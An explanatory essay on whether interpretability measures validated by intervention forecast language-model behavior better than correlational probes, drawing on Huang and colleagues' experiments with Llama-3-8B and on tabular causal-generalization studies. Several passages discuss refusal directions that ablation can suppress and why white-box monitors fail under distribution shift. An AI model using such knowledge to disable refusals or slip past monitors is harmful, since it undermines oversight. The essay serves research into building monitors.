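# Whether causally validated internal measures forecast behavior better than correlational probes

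## Probes, interventions and what counts as a forecast

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. In a language model, that means studying long vectors of numbers, which researchers can record, classify and overwrite while the model runs. Much of this work aims at explanation, but some uses the internal numbers to predict what a model will do, ideally in situations that nobody has tested. Researchers can choose the measure that best classifies examples with known outcomes, or choose one because changing it changes the model's behavior. Experimental results are mixed on whether this causal evidence leads to better forecasts.

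Suppose a chat model refuses harmful requests, and its developer wants to know whether it will still refuse them in new wordings or another language. The developer has two internal measures. One separates refused from answered requests in the test set almost perfectly. The other separates them somewhat less well, but raising or lowering it during a run makes the model start or stop refusing. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal interpretability, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case. A model's refusal may depend on an internal concept of toxicity or on superficial correlates of toxicity, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. They expect refusal that depends on toxicity itself to generalize much more reliably. If toxic prompts and mentions of those groups always occurred together in the test set, the developer cannot tell from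 classification accuracy alone which of them the model responds to.

### Reading activations

An activation x is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token (a word or piece of a word). A direction r is another vector in the same space. If r has length 1, the dot product x·r is a single number, called the projection, that measures how far x extends along r. Many of the relevant measures are projections, and they differ mainly in how researchers chose r.

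A linear probe is a classifier on activations. For a yes/no label it has the form

p(y = 1 | x) = σ(r·x + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts r and the offset b until the predicted probabilities fit the labeled examples. The difference of means needs no training. Researchers average the activations of each class and subtract:

r = μ₁ − μ₀.

Either one is a correlational probe if the only reason for choosing it is how well it separates the labels.

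The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the measure scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC depends only on how examples are ranked, it can stay the same on new data even as a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold starts to raise false alarms or miss positives.

Scores also depend heavily on where the test examples come from. In-distribution test inputs resemble the data used to fit the measure, and out-of-distribution inputs differ from that data in some stated way. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes meant to detect intent from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.998 in distribution. When the experimenters held out each of 29 datasets in turn and retrained on the other 28, the best probe type averaged 0.918 on the held-out sets that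 contained both classes. Accuracy varied far more across held-out datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, than under ordinary cross-validation, where it was 0.01. The paper's explanation is that the training data tie intent to surface features of particular datasets, so the probes detect a mixture of the two.

### Changing activations

Steering adds a direction to the activation during a run, with a strength α:

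x′ = x + αr.

It tests whether pushing along r is enough to change the behavior. Ablation removes a direction or a component, and for a direction of length 1 the formula is

x′ = x − (x·r)r.

Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on what researchers removed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) studies refusal by both adding a direction to the model's activations and removing it. The direction is the difference between average activations on prompts that call for non-compliance and on benign prompts. Adding it is meant to induce refusal, and projecting it out is meant to suppress refusal. According to the paper, these edits test whether the direction is relevant but do not establish that refusal passes through it.

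An interchange intervention borrows a value from another input. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use pairs such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". They run the model on both and overwrite the base activation x_b along one direction with the value from the source activation x_s:

x′ = x_b + (x_s·r − x_b·r)r.

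If the model now favors "are", then the information in r is enough to switch the verb. They measure the effect with a log odds ratio, which is how far the swap moves the odds from one verb to the other.

Researchers can also train a direction to succeed at such swaps, using a method called distributed alignment search. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model that Arora and colleagues tested, directions from this search had an average effect of 9.95, compared with 3.42 for directions from linear probes. But the search is flexible enough to make a model produce arbitrary input–output pairings. After correction for this, the average effect was 2.48 for the search and 3.79 for linear probes. A large intervention effect can therefore partly reflect how hard researchers searched for it.

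A causally validated measure is an internal measure that researchers keep because intervening on it changed the model's behavior. The type of intervention matters, since a direction can pass a steering test and fail an ablation test. The label describes the evidence for a vector, regardless of how the vector was derived. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) illustrates this with a model under conflicting instructions. The difference of means gave the cleanest linear separation of the cases, but steering along it reached only 0.156 on the study's success measure and caused refusals and repetition. The direction that steered best, at 0.530, was the average of four linear probes, which were trained as classifiers, one for each type of conflict, before steering validated their average causally.

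Conversely, researchers may be able to read a variable off the activations even though it has no causal connection to the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations epiphenomenal and treats readout plus steering as a stricter test than either alone.

### Three kinds of forecast

A forecast is a prediction of behavior on inputs, tasks or model versions that researchers did not use to build or select the measure. Studies tend to call three different achievements "generalization".

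One kind of forecast predicts the same behavior on new inputs, and a fitted probe can do this even when the data change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests this on binding errors, where a model mixes up which item in its prompt goes with which. It compares a probe, fitted once and then frozen, with the model's own confidence as a predictor of error. The probe did better in all six models, whether the unfamiliar element was the vocabulary, the distracting prose or the amount of interference. Its mean advantage was 0.100, with a 95% interval from 0.065 to 0.136. With two changes at once, it did better in five of the six models.

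Another kind of forecast predicts a different behavior from the one used to find the direction. For example, a direction found from refusals of harmful requests might be used to forecast refusals of harmless ones. This requires both a stable reading and some internal cause that the two behaviors share. Evidence that the direction controls refusals of harmful requests does not show that they share one.

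The last is to predict the behavior of a changed model, either a later version after further training or a different model altogether. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a practical use for this, in which someone develops a monitor on an accessible model and dataset and someone else applies it to another model on private data. The coordinates of one network's activations need not match another's, so the paper builds its probes on anchor examples instead. Ordinary probes did poorly on new data even when the model stayed the same. When they were moved from MATH to GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems, their AUROC was 0.630, compared with 0.753 for the anchored probes. Anchoring brought no average gain in a test between two safety datasets, where the anchored probes scored 0.779 and the ordinary probes 0.783.

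An intervention such as an ablation provides evidence about one behavior in one set of weights. It is most relevant to forecasting how that same model will behave on new inputs. After fine-tuning, researchers would have to repeat the intervention to know whether the result still holds.

A truth probe that sorts statements into true and false differs from all three because it classifies text. It forecasts behavior only once somebody checks it against what the model goes on to do. Even the classification can rely on a proxy for truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how early truth probes failed on simple negated statements, which led Marks and Tegmark to suspect that the probes were detecting features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

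### Why a mediator should predict better after a shift

The general argument is older than language models. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observe that a causal model generally predicts as well after an intervention on the variables as before it, while a non-causal model's predictions can be badly wrong. They use this difference to look for causes by collecting the models whose accuracy stays constant across settings.

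Inside a network, the role of the cause falls to a mediator. An internal variable z mediates a behavior when the input's influence on the behavior passes through it. Mueller and colleagues measure this with the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here x is the input, m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of refusal, and z₁ is the value z takes on an ordinary run. The do(·) marks a value the experimenter imposes. A large difference means the output depends on z for this input.

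From there the case for causal measures goes as follows.

1. On the inputs studied so far, the input affects the behavior by way of z.
2. Some other internal feature c goes along with z, because inputs that raise z also tend to raise c.
3. That companionship is a fact about the inputs, and new inputs can end it.
4. The step from z to the behavior is a fact about the network's weights, which new inputs leave alone.
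5. So a reading of z should go on predicting the behavior after the shift, and a reading of c may not.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same intuition that only features a model uses can reliably indicate whether its answer will be right.

Step 4 is the weak step. The weights are fixed, but the effect of z also depends on the rest of the activation, and the conclusion requires three assumptions that can fail on new inputs.

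The path from z to the behavior has to stay the same across contexts. Later layers may respond differently to the same value of z in a new context, and the effect of changing z may not be linear even in the original context.

Causal claims based on activation patching, the family of methods that includes interchange interventions, require that no other path takes over. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a paper about the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists two versions of this requirement. The components under study must account for every causal pathway, and the patch must not activate parallel circuits that were dormant. Networks are known to violate the second requirement through self-repair, in which other parts compensate for an ablated one.

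The reading also has to stay accurate, because a mediator can keep driving the behavior after the vector that researchers use to read it stops tracking it well. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds something similar for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The relation between the activations and correctness changed between distributions, though the information was still present, since probes trained and tested on each distribution separately still did well. Causal validation gives only limited protection against this problem, because it shows that writing along r changes the behavior but doesn't show how precisely the projection onto r measures the mediator's natural value.

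### A toy case

Suppose a single yes/no variable inside a model, the mediator, determines whether the model refuses, and both outcomes are equally common. Researchers can read the mediator with 90% accuracy. They can read a correlate with 99% accuracy, and the correlate matches the mediator in 95% of training examples. Reading errors are independent of everything else.

A reading of the correlate predicts the behavior when the reading is right and the correlate agrees with the mediator, or when the reading is wrong and the correlate disagrees:

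0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941.

Selecting by accuracy therefore picks the correlate reading, which scores 94.1% against 90% for the mediator reading, whereas selecting by intervention picks the mediator, because changing the correlate doesn't affect refusal. If the inputs shift so that the correlate and mediator agree only half the time, the correlate reading's accuracy drops to 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is chance, while the mediator reading still scores 90%.

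The trouble comes with another sort of shift. Let a second path, inactive during training, reverse the behavior in 30% of the new cases. The mediator reading now succeeds when it is right and nothing reverses the behavior, or when it is wrong and something does:

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

No intervention on the training prompts would have given warning of this, because the second path was silent there.

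| Situation | Mediator reading | Correlate reading |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 90% | 94.1% |
| Correlate agrees with mediator in 91% of cases | 90% | 90.2% |
| Correlate agrees with mediator in 50% of cases | 90% | 50% |
| Agreement still 95%, second path reverses 30% of cases | 66% | 67.6% |

The second row shows that a mild shift still favors the correlate, which with these numbers stays ahead until agreement falls below about 90.8%. The causal measure forecasts better only when the shift lowers agreement enough to outweigh its less accurate reading.

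Evidence from outside interpretability suggests that this also happens with real data. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) selected the features that causally influence the target in each prediction task. In every task, predictors that used all available features were more accurate than the causal ones, both in the original domain and in the new one. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy between domains. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features had changed their relation to the target, and that some non-causal features helped because they happened to be stable. On this view, the study shows that the assumptions of causal generalization failed, but does not refute the principle. That seems a fair defense of the theory, but it is less helpful to someone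 who has to choose a predictor before knowing which relations will hold. The analogy is also loose, since nobody could set a variable inside the systems in those tasks, as researchers can with a language model.

### What a successful intervention supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position* (a different position paper from Lin and Liu's), sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, with refusal as their running example. Its three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next.

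An internal representation h is associated with refusal if it predicts refusal, or formally if p(y | h) differs from p(y), where y is whether the model refuses. Refusal can then be decoded from the layer h comes from, but this doesn't show that the layer helps produce refusal. An earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both h and refusal, and the observations would look identical.

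Intervention can test whether h affects refusal or only correlates with it. Researchers set h to a chosen value h̃, overriding whatever normally determines it, and compare the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate. A difference shows that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to novel jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

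A counterfactual claim is about one particular run. For example, after a jailbreak succeeds on a prompt, a researcher might claim that a certain change in the activations would have made the model refuse. To support that claim, researchers need a structural model of how the variables interact, because they must specify what stays fixed about the run while the activations change. Overwriting an activation makes the change but doesn't specify what stays fixed.

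Most interventional results are averages. For a set of components S, a typical experiment establishes that

E over x ~ p of p(y | do(h_S := h̃_S), x) ≠ E over x ~ p of p(y | x),

where x ~ p means that the prompts come from the tested distribution. An average can hide a good deal. If steering produces refusal on 60 of 100 prompts that the model used to answer, and ends it on 20 that the model used to refuse, refusals rise by 40, and that figure does not tell anyone what will happen on the next prompt. Nor need the average hold when prompts come from somewhere else. Causal inference has a theory of when an effect carries over from one setting to another, under the name of transportability, and Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability has largely not adopted it.

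Even when a measure has been causally validated, a monitor that uses it only reads activations and does not change them. To forecast behavior, the monitor needs p(y | h) on the new inputs, which is an associational quantity. The earlier interventions only give a reason to expect this relation to resemble the one on the old inputs. The conference abstract of *Position* says that interventions support cause-and-effect claims "but not necessarily predictions of model behaviour". It also groups predictions on unseen examples with counterfactuals as claims that current studies often cannot verify. That seems too pessimistic for plain forecasts, since anyone can run the model on the new prompt and see whether it refuses. It does fit counterfactuals, because the same run cannot be observed under an intervention that never took place.

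A direction can pass an intervention test without being the one the behavior ordinarily depends on. Its value on a run without intervention then need not track the behavior at all. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching what looked like the correct direction produced the expected change in behavior, but so did activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace. For steering vectors, Joshi and colleagues list transfer across distributions among the evidence that would show that a stable internal variable is involved. Part of the evidence for calling a measure causal therefore has to come from the same out-of-distribution tests that it was supposed to help predict.

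## Predicting correct answers when a task is altered

In a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Huang and colleagues tested whether internal measures built on the ordinary version of a task could predict which answers a model would get right on altered versions. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Because they trained the same kind of probe at causally validated sites and at other sites in the model, their results show fairly directly how much choosing a site by its causal role helps prediction.

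The experiments used five tasks. PriceTag asks whether a price lies within a range. Indirect object identification (IOI) asks which of two names in a sentence appears only once. RAVEL asks which country a city is in, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In UnlearnHP, the model is told to pretend it knows nothing about Harry Potter. A user then asks which book a passage comes from, and a correct answer doesn't reveal the book.

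| Task | Alteration | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Lira signs replace dollar signs | 96% → 91% |
| PriceTag | Typos | 96% → 80% |
| IOI | Names of Chinese poets | 98% → 83% |
| IOI | Rewording as a story with a question | 98% → 71% |
| RAVEL | Japanese labels in the prompt | 90% → 86% |
| RAVEL | Example cities all from one country | 90% → 78% |
| MMLU | Options labeled Alfa, Bravo and so on | 65% → 60% |
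| MMLU | Extra option: "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Longer passages | 97% → 96% |
| UnlearnHP | Reworded request | 97% → 92% |

Huang and colleagues looked for alterations that lowered accuracy but left the method for solving the task unchanged. For example, adding a lira sign doesn't change whether 7 lies between 5 and 9. According to the mediation argument, these are the shifts on which causal measures should predict better. Success on them supports the argument, but it is weak evidence about shifts that activate another path to the answer.

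### Finding the causal variable

Distributed alignment search starts with a guess about how the model solves the task. For IOI, Huang and colleagues took this guess from earlier interpretability research: the model works out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in that place. The search looks for the part of the activation that holds the intermediate result, called the position variable.

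One round of the search goes like this.

1. Take a base prompt that the model answers correctly, such as "Anna and Ben were working at the bakery. Ben decided to give a cup to". The answer is Anna, so the position is "first".
2. Take a source prompt with the other position, such as "Carl and Dora were working at the school. Carl decided to give a book to". The answer is Dora, so the position is "second".
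3. Work out what the base answer would be if its position were "second". Under the assumed algorithm, it would be Ben.
4. Copy part of the source activation into the base run and see how much probability the model now gives to Ben.
5. Adjust the choice of part to raise that probability.

The copying step is an interchange intervention along several directions at once:

x′ = x_b + QᵀQ(x_s − x_b).

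The rows of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, and multiplying by QᵀQ keeps only the part of the difference between the two activations that lies along them. If Q has a single row, this is the one-direction swap from *CausalGym*. Training changes Q but not the model's weights. Huang and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 pairs of prompts, all drawn from prompts that the model had answered correctly.

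They measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the assumed algorithm predicts. One direction was enough for PriceTag and four for MMLU and UnlearnHP, but IOI needed 256 and RAVEL 1,024, which is a quarter of the model's activation space. A search over that many directions could easily overfit, and Arora and colleagues had already found that this kind of search can force arbitrary input–output pairings. The forecasts are a partial check on this, since there is no obvious reason an arbitrary mapping would predict errors on altered prompts.

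### From the variable to a forecast

The best-performing method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from the altered run into familiar ones. Suppose an altered IOI prompt mentions the poets Li Bai and Du Fu, repeats Du Fu, and the model answers Li Bai. That answer implies the position "first". The experimenter copies the position variable from this run into the run on Carl and Dora, where the model normally answers Dora. If the copied activation holds "first" in the usual form, the model should now answer Carl. The experimenter repeats this with other familiar prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer, and a high score counts as a prediction that the original answer was correct.

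In the notation that Huang and colleagues use, V is the variable, B is everything else in the activation (the background) and Y is the answer. Each swap gives one sample of P(Y | V, B), and the score averages over backgrounds:

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

The reasoning is that a model that solves the task systematically should produce the same answer from the same V, whatever surrounds it. If the altered prompt has garbled V, or if the model reached its answer another way, the swaps should often fail.

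PriceTag needs two variables, one for whether the price is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. If the model says yes to an altered prompt, both checks should have passed. The experimenter copies each check's result into a familiar run in which only that check failed, which should turn a no into a yes. If the model says no, the experimenter copies each result into a run in which both checks passed, and only the failed one should turn the yes into a no. Huang and colleagues noticed that the model may also skip the upper-bound check once the lower one has failed.

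The method can miss errors, depending on how the experimenter chooses the expected value of V. Huang and colleagues allow this value to come from either the altered prompt or the model's answer to it. Suppose it comes from the answer, and the model cleanly but wrongly computes "second" and so answers Du Fu. The result of every swap will then be consistent with that answer, and the method will classify the error as correct. Taking the value from the prompt would catch this error, but anyone who can work out the position from the prompt already knows the right answer.

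Value probing does not require the swaps. A linear classifier learns to recognize the value of V, here "first" or "second", from the activation along the directions that the search found. The probability it gives to the most likely value on a new prompt is used as the forecast that the answer will be correct. The classifier needs no examples of wrong answers, because it learns to recognize V rather than correctness. Huang and colleagues expect it to have low confidence when an activation falls between those of the known values or outside the region they occupy. Low confidence outside that region is doubtful when V has only two values, since a linear classifier becomes more confident the farther an activation lies from its boundary, even if the activation is unlike any it was trained on.

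The remaining internal method is a correctness probe, a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues applied it to the causal variable, the last token of the prompt (a common default in earlier work) and background variables, which play no part in the assumed algorithm. As a baseline that doesn't use activations, they used the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability it gave to its answer tokens.

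### One probe at two sites

On ordinary prompts, the probe did better on the causal variable than on the last token in only one of the five tasks, IOI, where its AUROC was 0.914 against 0.822. Its AUROC was the same at both sites for PriceTag (0.955), RAVEL (0.895), MMLU (0.804) and UnlearnHP (0.940), so someone choosing a monitor by its score on ordinary prompts would have had no reason to prefer the causal variable for those four tasks.

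The sites differed in how well they predicted correct answers on the altered prompts. All the test sets contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the confidence column uses the first tokens of the model's output.

| Altered task | Confidence | Probe at last prompt token | Probe at causal variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, lira signs | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| PriceTag, typos | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.862 |
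| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 |
| IOI, reworded | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.665 |
| RAVEL, Japanese labels | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| RAVEL, one-country examples | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.917 |
| MMLU, new option labels | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.828 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 |
| Mean | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.781 |

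The causal site's mean advantage over the last prompt token is 0.067 across ten rows. In the four rows for MMLU and UnlearnHP, the search located the causal variable at the last prompt token, so both columns refer to the same site and there can be no difference. In the other six, the mean is 0.809 at the causal site and 0.697 at the last prompt token, and the causal site scores higher in all six. These rows cover only three tasks, though, and IOI accounts for almost two thirds of the total gain. The average advantage on PriceTag and RAVEL alone is 0.062.

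Huang and colleagues also mapped probe scores across many positions and layers. Many sites predicted correctness on ordinary prompts, but few still did on altered ones, and those few coincided with the sites where interventions changed the model's answer. This makes it less likely that the last token was just an unlucky choice for comparison.

Still, even the probe at the causal variable did worse when the prompts used lira signs instead of dollar signs, with its score falling from 0.955 to 0.693. It had learned to separate right from wrong answers on dollar prompts, and much of what it had learned did not apply to lira prompts.

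It is also unclear whether this probe read the causal directions. On MMLU, the two probes' results matched to three decimals on ordinary prompts and on both altered versions, which would be odd if one probe had read only the four directions that the search found. This probe probably read the whole activation at the causal site. If so, the comparison shows that interventions helped Huang and colleagues find a good site to probe, but it doesn't test whether the validated directions themselves are the best ones to read.

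Value probing comes closer to such a test, because its classifier uses the variable's own directions. It averaged 0.745 on the altered tasks, above the last-token probe's 0.714 but below the 0.781 of the correctness probe at the causal site. The last-token probe had the advantage of wrong answers in its training data. On reworded IOI, value probing scored 0.805, while the last-token probe was at or below chance, but with Chinese names its 0.611 was no real improvement on 0.607.

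The way Huang and colleagues chose the sites further blurs the contrast between causally validated measures and correlational probes. They used interventions to find candidate sites, then used predictive performance to help choose among them. For each task, they list several neighboring layers around the one with the highest AUROC. This is a sensible way to build a monitor, but it means the measure was selected partly for how well it predicts, not only for its causal effect.

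### Simulation and the size of the shift

Counterfactual simulation averaged 0.862 across the altered tasks and scored highest on eight of the ten. With Chinese names in IOI it scored 0.997, almost the same as its 0.999 on ordinary prompts. The paper's introduction reports an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods, which matches the difference between simulation's average and the 0.723 for confidence. That improvement therefore reflects a change of method as well as the choice of a causal site. Simulation scored 0.148 higher than the last-token probe. Moving the probe to the causal site accounts for 0.067 of that gain, and replacing the probe with simulation accounts for the other 0.081.

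Simulation replaces the probe with new interventions for every answer. These interventions test whether the variable from the altered run still has its expected effect, at least when it is placed in a familiar context. The paper's best result therefore supports intervening at prediction time more strongly than it supports reading a measure that passed an intervention test earlier.

The scoring method also made a large difference. On PriceTag with lira signs, simulation reached 0.856 when Huang and colleagues extracted the yes or no from each output, which requires knowing the answer's format in advance. It reached only 0.624 when they used the probabilities of the output's first tokens.

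A further experiment on RAVEL varied the size of the shift. The prompt gave two example cities from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere, and Huang and colleagues tried seven countries. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and confidence scored 0.933 against 0.932 for simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence to 0.739, while simulation held at 0.931. As with the correlate in the toy case, a signal that was easy to compute did just as well until the shift became large. The confidence figures use a temperature of 2, which flattens the output probabilities and was the better of the two temperatures tried.

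### Where other signals predicted better

Confidence can predict correct answers very well, but its score on familiar prompts is a poor guide to when it will fail. On the longer Harry Potter passages, confidence measured only on the tokens that contain the answer scored 0.931, compared with 0.860 for simulation and 0.828 for the probe at the causal variable. On the reworded version of the same task, it scored 0.491, which is chance. Its score also depended on temperature. On RAVEL with one-country examples, answer-token confidence scored 0.739 at a temperature of 1 and 0.504 at a temperature of 2, and Huang and colleagues found that the best temperature on ordinary prompts didn't carry over to altered ones.

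On MMLU, confidence predicted correct answers better than simulation even without a shift (0.810 to 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because questions on law and algebra share little beyond their multiple-choice format, so the assumed algorithm covers only a small part of how the model answers. Their conference poster includes an algebra question whose right answer is 4, option B. After the options are relabeled, the poster gives the answer as "Delta", which stands for 6. The position variable can help show whether the model turned its choice into a label in the usual way, but not whether the algebra behind the choice was sound.

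Probes on background variables also sometimes beat probes on causal ones. On reworded IOI, the background probe scored 0.749 and the causal probe 0.665. The background probe also scored higher on MMLU with the extra option (0.698 to 0.694) and on reworded UnlearnHP (0.660 to 0.650), though those margins are within the variation between random splits of the data. Averaged over all ten alterations, the background probe was the weakest of the three, at 0.684. A correlate can still predict correct answers after a particular alteration by luck, or because it tracks something about the prompt's difficulty that the rewording doesn't change, but a researcher couldn't identify such correlates from the causal analysis.

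### Strong causes that predict poorly

Huang and colleagues also asked whether a better causal account of a variable gives better forecasts. Across many candidate sites, interchange intervention accuracy and AUROC rose together. This is some of the clearest evidence in the paper that causal explanation and prediction are related, because it covers degrees of causal success rather than only a split between causal and non-causal sites.

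The relation did not hold near the top of the range. Some representations in early layers had interchange intervention accuracy close to 1 but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues say this is probably because the model computes these representations easily whether or not its final answer is right.

In PriceTag, a representation could pass a causal test and still not help predict whether the model will answer correctly. Suppose an early layer always represents the item's price correctly. Swapping in another price would reliably change the answer, so the representation would score very high on the causal test. But if every error comes later, when the model compares the price with the bounds, the early representation looks the same before right and wrong answers, and a probe on it can predict errors no better than chance.

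A variable can be necessary for a behavior and still be useless for forecasting it. To predict errors, a measure has to vary with whatever goes wrong, and an intervention doesn't test for that because the experimenter creates the variation. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two representations do equally well under intervention, the one with the higher AUROC should be preferred. That would make predictive success a criterion for choosing between causal accounts, whereas the mediation argument usually goes from causal role to predictive success.

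### What the method needs

The search requires a hypothesis about the algorithm. For PriceTag and IOI, that hypothesis is easy to write down, but it is just as easy to write a short program that computes the right answer and use it to check the model's output. These tasks are therefore useful for testing the theory but don't illustrate a practical need well. Correctness is harder to check on MMLU, where only part of the algorithm is known. Huang and colleagues argue that knowing part of the algorithm is often enough, since many real tasks share a format such as multiple choice. They suggest medical record-keeping, with outputs that refer symbolically to structured data, as one possible use, but they did not test it.

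Simulation also requires the model's answer and a lot of computation. It can predict whether an existing answer is right, but not what the model is about to say. If an answer has N tokens and the experimenter uses K familiar prompts, the check takes about N × K runs of the network. For PriceTag, Huang and colleagues decoded 98 tokens per output. They skipped simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation, and they tested other models only on ordinary RAVEL prompts, so all the results on altered tasks come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

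Errors can be much rarer in use than in the balanced test sets. On the longer Harry Potter passages, the model was right 96% of the time. In 100 such cases, a monitor that flagged 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would catch about 3 of the 4 errors and raise about 19 false alarms.

Finally, correctness is a relation between an answer and an external standard, not a disposition like honesty or a tendency to flatter, for which no task algorithm is available to guide the search. UnlearnHP is the closest task to a disposition, since the model has to follow an instruction and the causal variable is whether to refuse. But it is one of the tasks where the causal variable is at the last prompt token, so we learn nothing more about it by comparing sites.

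### The opposite result on tabular data

The same general idea did badly in the study by Nastl and Hardt mentioned earlier, where predictors using every available feature beat those using only causal features on all 16 tasks, which ranged from health to politics. In their diabetes task, a predictor trained on some racial groups has to work on another. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classed four as clearly causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of "arguably causal" features added others such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but may also change because of a diagnosis. They put hypertension and heart disease in a separate group because diabetes raises the risk of both.

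Across the tasks, the wider set of causal features predicted better than the narrow one. Some tasks also had features that the target affects, and adding these to the causal features improved predictions in the new domain. Diabetes affects heart disease, for example, so heart disease helps predict diabetes wherever the link between them holds. Training methods meant to find causal relations did no better than standard methods trained on the causal features.

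The difference in the number of features explains part of the result. For hospital mortality, the narrow causal set had five features and the full set had 7,491. The full set included the causal features, so the better-performing predictors could use those as well as the rest. Huang and colleagues did not test an equivalent of the full set. They compared one site in the network with another, and a probe that read the causal variable together with all the other sites might have predicted better than either. The tabular results suggest that such a probe is worth testing.

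Nastl and Hardt do not think they have refuted the theory, which makes a promise about the worst case. With features Z, target Y, a predictor f_θ and a loss ℓ, the causal coefficients satisfy

θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(Z))],

where Q ranges over all the distributions that someone could create by setting the features to any values, however extreme. A predictor can have the smallest error in the worst of these worlds and still lose in an ordinary one. The theorem also assumes that the data include all the direct causes of the target and that the mechanism stays the same between domains. Nastl and Hardt doubt that either is realistic for data like theirs, and they put the burden on supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where the methods win.

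The reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, that some of the causal features had themselves shifted, rests on three of the datasets with the largest gaps. In the income data, for instance, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relation to income changed a good deal between domains. The authors take this to mean either that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that unmeasured factors were at work. To show that causal predictors can win, they simulate a target

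y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the cause, r is a set of non-causal features, and s controls how r relates to y. They train with s = 1. When s stays at 1, the predictor with all features does better. When s switches to −1, the predictor that uses only x does better.

The formula also gives the point at which the advantage changes hands. Assume that r averages zero and varies independently of x, that the noise has variance 1, and that b·r has variance B. With enough training data, the mean squared errors are

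all features: 1 + (1 − s)²B

cause only: 1 + s²B.

The two errors are equal at s = ½, so dropping the non-causal features reduces error once their relation to the outcome has lost more than half its strength, even if it hasn't reversed. At s = −1, the error is 1 + 4B with those features and 1 + B without them, so relying on the wrong features can increase error severely. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features also predicted better only after a strong shift.

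This helps reconcile the tabular results with those for Llama. Huang and colleagues chose alterations that damaged the model's performance, and simulation's lead over confidence on RAVEL grew as the damage increased. Nastl and Hardt used naturally occurring shifts between real populations. Both kinds of shift will occur where an internal measure is deployed, and their size is usually unknown beforehand.

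### Forecasting from structures that a model doesn't rely on

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior. Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found a counterexample in much smaller networks. They trained 270 transformers (the type of network behind language models) to judge strings of parentheses. Each training string either was properly nested, as in (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could get every example right by checking the nesting or by counting. The out-of-distribution test used strings like ))((, which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, so the two rules give different answers.

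All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but they differed in whether they applied the nesting rule to new ones. Li and colleagues tried to predict this difference from attention heads, components that determine how much weight a network gives to earlier tokens. Networks were more likely to apply the rule to new strings if they had at least one head whose attention pattern followed nesting depth on familiar strings. The presence of such a head helped predict the result even when the researchers already knew the network's number of layers and training settings.

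When Li and colleagues ablated the patterns by making the attention uniform, they found that the heads often did not support the nesting rule. Some heads suppressed it, so removing their pattern made the network follow the rule more closely. Li and colleagues regard the heads as traces of the algorithm a network has learned, which are informative about the algorithm even when they don't carry it out.

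Their forecast differs in kind from the one Huang and colleagues attempted. It concerns which rule a whole network will follow, and it rests on a correlation across hundreds of networks trained for the purpose, whereas nobody has that many retrained copies of a large chat model. *Inside-Out*, a 2026 paper on vision transformers, also aims to make forecasts about whole models, but it derives its metrics from circuits of causally interacting components. These metrics are meant for choosing a model for unlabeled data and monitoring it after deployment.

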